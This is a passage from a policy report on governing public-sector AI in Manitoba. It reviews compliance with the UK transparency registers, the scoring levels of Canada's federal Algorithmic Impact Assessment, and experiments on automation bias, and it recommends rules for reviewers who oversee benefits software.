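The early figures were low even though government bodies were already using AI. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) cited a survey in which 37% of 87 government bodies, or about 32, had deployed AI by early 2024. Computer Weekly reported that only eight of 32 organizations in the National Audit Office's survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. The committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardizing public trust. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that only 18 of the 33 records came from central government in January 2025, almost a year after publishing became mandatory.

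The count then almost quadrupled in just over a year. The government had promised that by the end of 2025 its departments would publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the departments met this target, though the target excluded the public bodies attached to them.

A funding rule may also have helped. Murray (2026) explained in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a relevant tool. The effect of this rule is hard to separate from that of the deadline, but both gave departments a more definite reason to act than the original mandate had. Murray also acknowledged that the government had no central tally of the AI tools it was using, so the UK cannot calculate what share of them its 125 records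 cover.

A published record can still be incomplete or out of date. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) points out that UK bodies write their own records, nobody verifies them, and there is no penalty for failing to update one. In 2022, two police forces published a record for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. It listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool was used. By 2025 the forces had not added the assessment, and the record did not mention that they had paused the project.

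### Who reads the registers

Residents are unlikely to read a register often. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks report for the UK government, called the subject "a very low engagement topic" and found that people wanted the information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

This division of labour can work. Pi and colleagues mention that civil society groups have used the UK records to investigate government algorithms. But the experts need more detail than registers usually give them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined how ombudsmen and civil society organizations could use the Dutch national register, with the entry for a system called Avola as its case. The information was so abstract that the entry raised more questions for them than it answered.

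All of this evidence may apply only partly to Manitoba. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which Leslie and Selman found that none of five jurisdictions had a comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standard for public-sector AI. A Manitoba regulation would be legally binding, so public bodies might comply with it better than UK departments initially did with a government policy.

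China shows that strong enforcement can fill a register without giving the public much information. The country can bar companies from launching AI services they have not registered, and the list had 5,822 entries by November 2025. But regulators keep most of the technical detail to themselves, and the public sees little more than each system's name, owner and purpose.

### How the federal impact assessment works

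Canada's federal government has required impact assessments since 2019 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy that binds only federal departments. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It would cover software that recommends whether to grant a benefit, but not a program that summarizes meetings.

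Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The questions cover the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the people it affects. Each answer adds points according to the risk it suggests, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguishes the levels by how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

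The level then determines what the department must do. As the directive stood in April 2024, the main requirements were:

| Level | Score | Effects of a decision | Outside review | Who may decide | Staff preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system alone | None required |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system alone | Documentation |
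| 3 | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | A training course |
| 4 | Over 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Recurring training |

A level 3 system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level 4 system needs approval from Treasury Board, the federal cabinet committee that oversees spending and administration.

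The scoring is practical because a department does not have to write a long study of a harmless tool, but also cannot treat a system that decides who may stay in Canada as low-risk. Similar scoring would suit Manitoba's school boards, which asked for requirements scaled to risk.

But the people who want to use the system answer the questions. The rent program in the previous section refused an applicant because its software had counted the sale of her car as income. Its staff could say that the program's decisions are reversible, since they can correct a mistake within a month or two. By then the applicant might have lost her apartment, which is much harder to reverse. If the staff's answer put the program at level 2, its software could refuse people with no human involvement, whereas at level 3 a person would have to make the final decision.

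A department can also lower its score by answering questions about how it plans to reduce the risks. If its answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A project that scored 55% would then drop from level 3 to level 2 and no longer need a person to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is sensible, but this deduction could let a department give up one of the most important safeguards because it had promised enough of the others.

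### Whether departments complete the assessments

Few impact assessments have been published. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the federal government had published only 18. Das and colleagues cite a database at Western University in Ontario in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment. They also found few completed assessments in the new federal register.

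The 4% figure is not a compliance rate, because many of the 303 tools may not have needed an assessment. They may not have helped make administrative decisions, or they may have been older than the requirement. But outsiders cannot easily tell which tools needed one, and departments decide for themselves whether the directive applies. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expresses similar doubt in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, writing that the assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data website, "and some are".

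The federal government has noticed some of these problems. In an official review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed outside peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the government was consulting on more changes by the fall of 2024. The directive has had four reviews in under six years, whereas Manitoba's Act requires only one report on each regulation.

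Even a completed assessment may leave out what matters most. The researchers who studied the Dutch register also obtained the human rights assessment for Avola and found it limited on certain critical points, including how anyone would evaluate the system. An assessment written before launch can only predict what will happen, and that prediction goes untested unless someone later checks whether the software refuses the wrong people.

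There seems to be no good study of whether the federal questionnaire has reduced harm. It may have led some departments to fix or drop risky projects before anyone outside heard about them, and a count of published assessments would miss that. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a duty to assess doesn't reliably produce assessments the public can read.

### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

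Human oversight is supposed to catch the errors that get past an impact assessment. Its main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong.

Even highly trained radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

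A larger experiment tested decisions closer to those that public bodies make. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

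Reviewers who see one application at a time are poorly placed to protect people from bias, because each recommendation may look plausible on its own. The pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of results, as a bias test does. Reviewers are much better placed to notice contradictions within a single application, such as a note about a car sale that conflicts with an income figure.

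*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Unlike in studies that find people trust computers too much, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They may still have been poor at spotting bad advice if they tend to defer to advice from any source. In that case, replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

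### The risk of false assurance

Some critics argue that weak oversight can be worse than none. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore give governments an excuse to use flawed software, and that they shift the blame for its mistakes onto front-line staff.

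Suppose a benefits program uses software to assess 1,000 applications a month, and the software gets 40 wrong. If an employee reviews the decisions and catches a quarter of the errors, the review helps ten people. The other 30 receive a wrong decision with the employee's signature on it. A manager who sees the signatures may assume the decisions are correct, and an applicant may be less likely to complain about a decision that a person seems to have checked.

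Whether the reviewer does more good than harm depends on what the program would have done without one. If it would have used the software anyway, catching ten errors is better than catching none. But if managers would have rejected the software without a reviewer, the results should be compared with those of the caseworkers it replaced. If those caseworkers made 20 mistakes a month, the program has become worse, partly because the promise of human oversight led managers to accept the software.

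Green's objection is therefore stronger against using a reviewer to justify otherwise unacceptable software than against adding a reviewer to software that already works well.

### Training, time and authority to overrule

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these experiments mostly test people in poor conditions. Participants may know little about the system's weaknesses, have little other information, or have no particular reason to disagree with it. Some evidence suggests that better conditions help.

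The most encouraging evidence on human oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score that helps them decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff could read the family's records and the caller's allegations, and they had the authority to depart from the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval.

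This study is more relevant to a welfare office than an experiment on X-rays is, but it covers only one agency and one particular fault. The staff also routinely made many of these decisions. People who spend all day approving a computer's recommendations may lose the skill or habit of questioning them.

Training can help if it shows people how the system fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people use a computer aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. The researchers warned that such training might reduce inadequate checking without eliminating it.

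General training in AI seems less reliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of it. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the study cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that the course was not enough to stop wrong advice from lowering their scores.

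Making people think before they see or accept an AI system's advice also helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait for the recommendation. People relied less on wrong advice than when they saw a recommendation with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a public body that chose software based on staff preferences might pick a less effective design.

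All of this takes time, which employers are most likely to cut. An employee who reviews 60 refusals in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, even without breaks. That may be enough to check one income figure, but probably not to read a medical file. Reviewing fewer decisions properly, such as every refusal but not every approval, would take less time than glancing at all of them.

### What this means for Manitoba's regulations

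A register is worth having, but few of the people an AI system affects will read it. A regulation under section 4 should therefore also require a notice in the decision letter whenever the decision relied on an AI recommendation. The notice could be short, as long as it gave the main reasons for the decision and named someone who could correct a mistake.

The list would be more reliable if every named body had to file a return, even with nothing to report. Manitoba could then tell a town that had no AI from one that had forgotten to file. The UK's experience suggests adding a firm deadline and refusing to fund a new system until its owner agrees to publish an entry. Cabinet could also use its power to add systems to the Act's definition, so that a case-processing tool like Chinook would be listed whether or not its owner called it AI.

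The federal questionnaire is a good starting point for impact assessments, and borrowing it would save Manitoba a lot of work. But the regulation should set a minimum impact level for the most serious uses instead of relying only on the questionnaire's score. Software that helps decide whether someone gets income support, housing or medical treatment could start at level 3, and promising other precautions should not lower that level. The public body should have to publish the assessment before using the system, then publish actual error rates after a year.

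Human oversight needs the most careful wording, because "an individual must oversee the system" would be easy to satisfy and might achieve almost nothing. For a benefits program, the regulation should require that the reviewer:

- sees the original application, and not only the software's summary of it
- has practised on real examples of the software's mistakes
- has a workload that leaves enough time for each file
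- can overrule the software without a manager's permission.

It should also require the program to test its reviewers. Every few months, someone could add 20 deliberately wrong recommendations to the files, count how many the reviewers caught, and remove the rest before any letters went out. Catching 18 would show that the oversight was working, but if the reviewers caught only five, the program should have to stop using the software for refusals until it had fixed the problem. Cabinet can already impose that condition under section 4.
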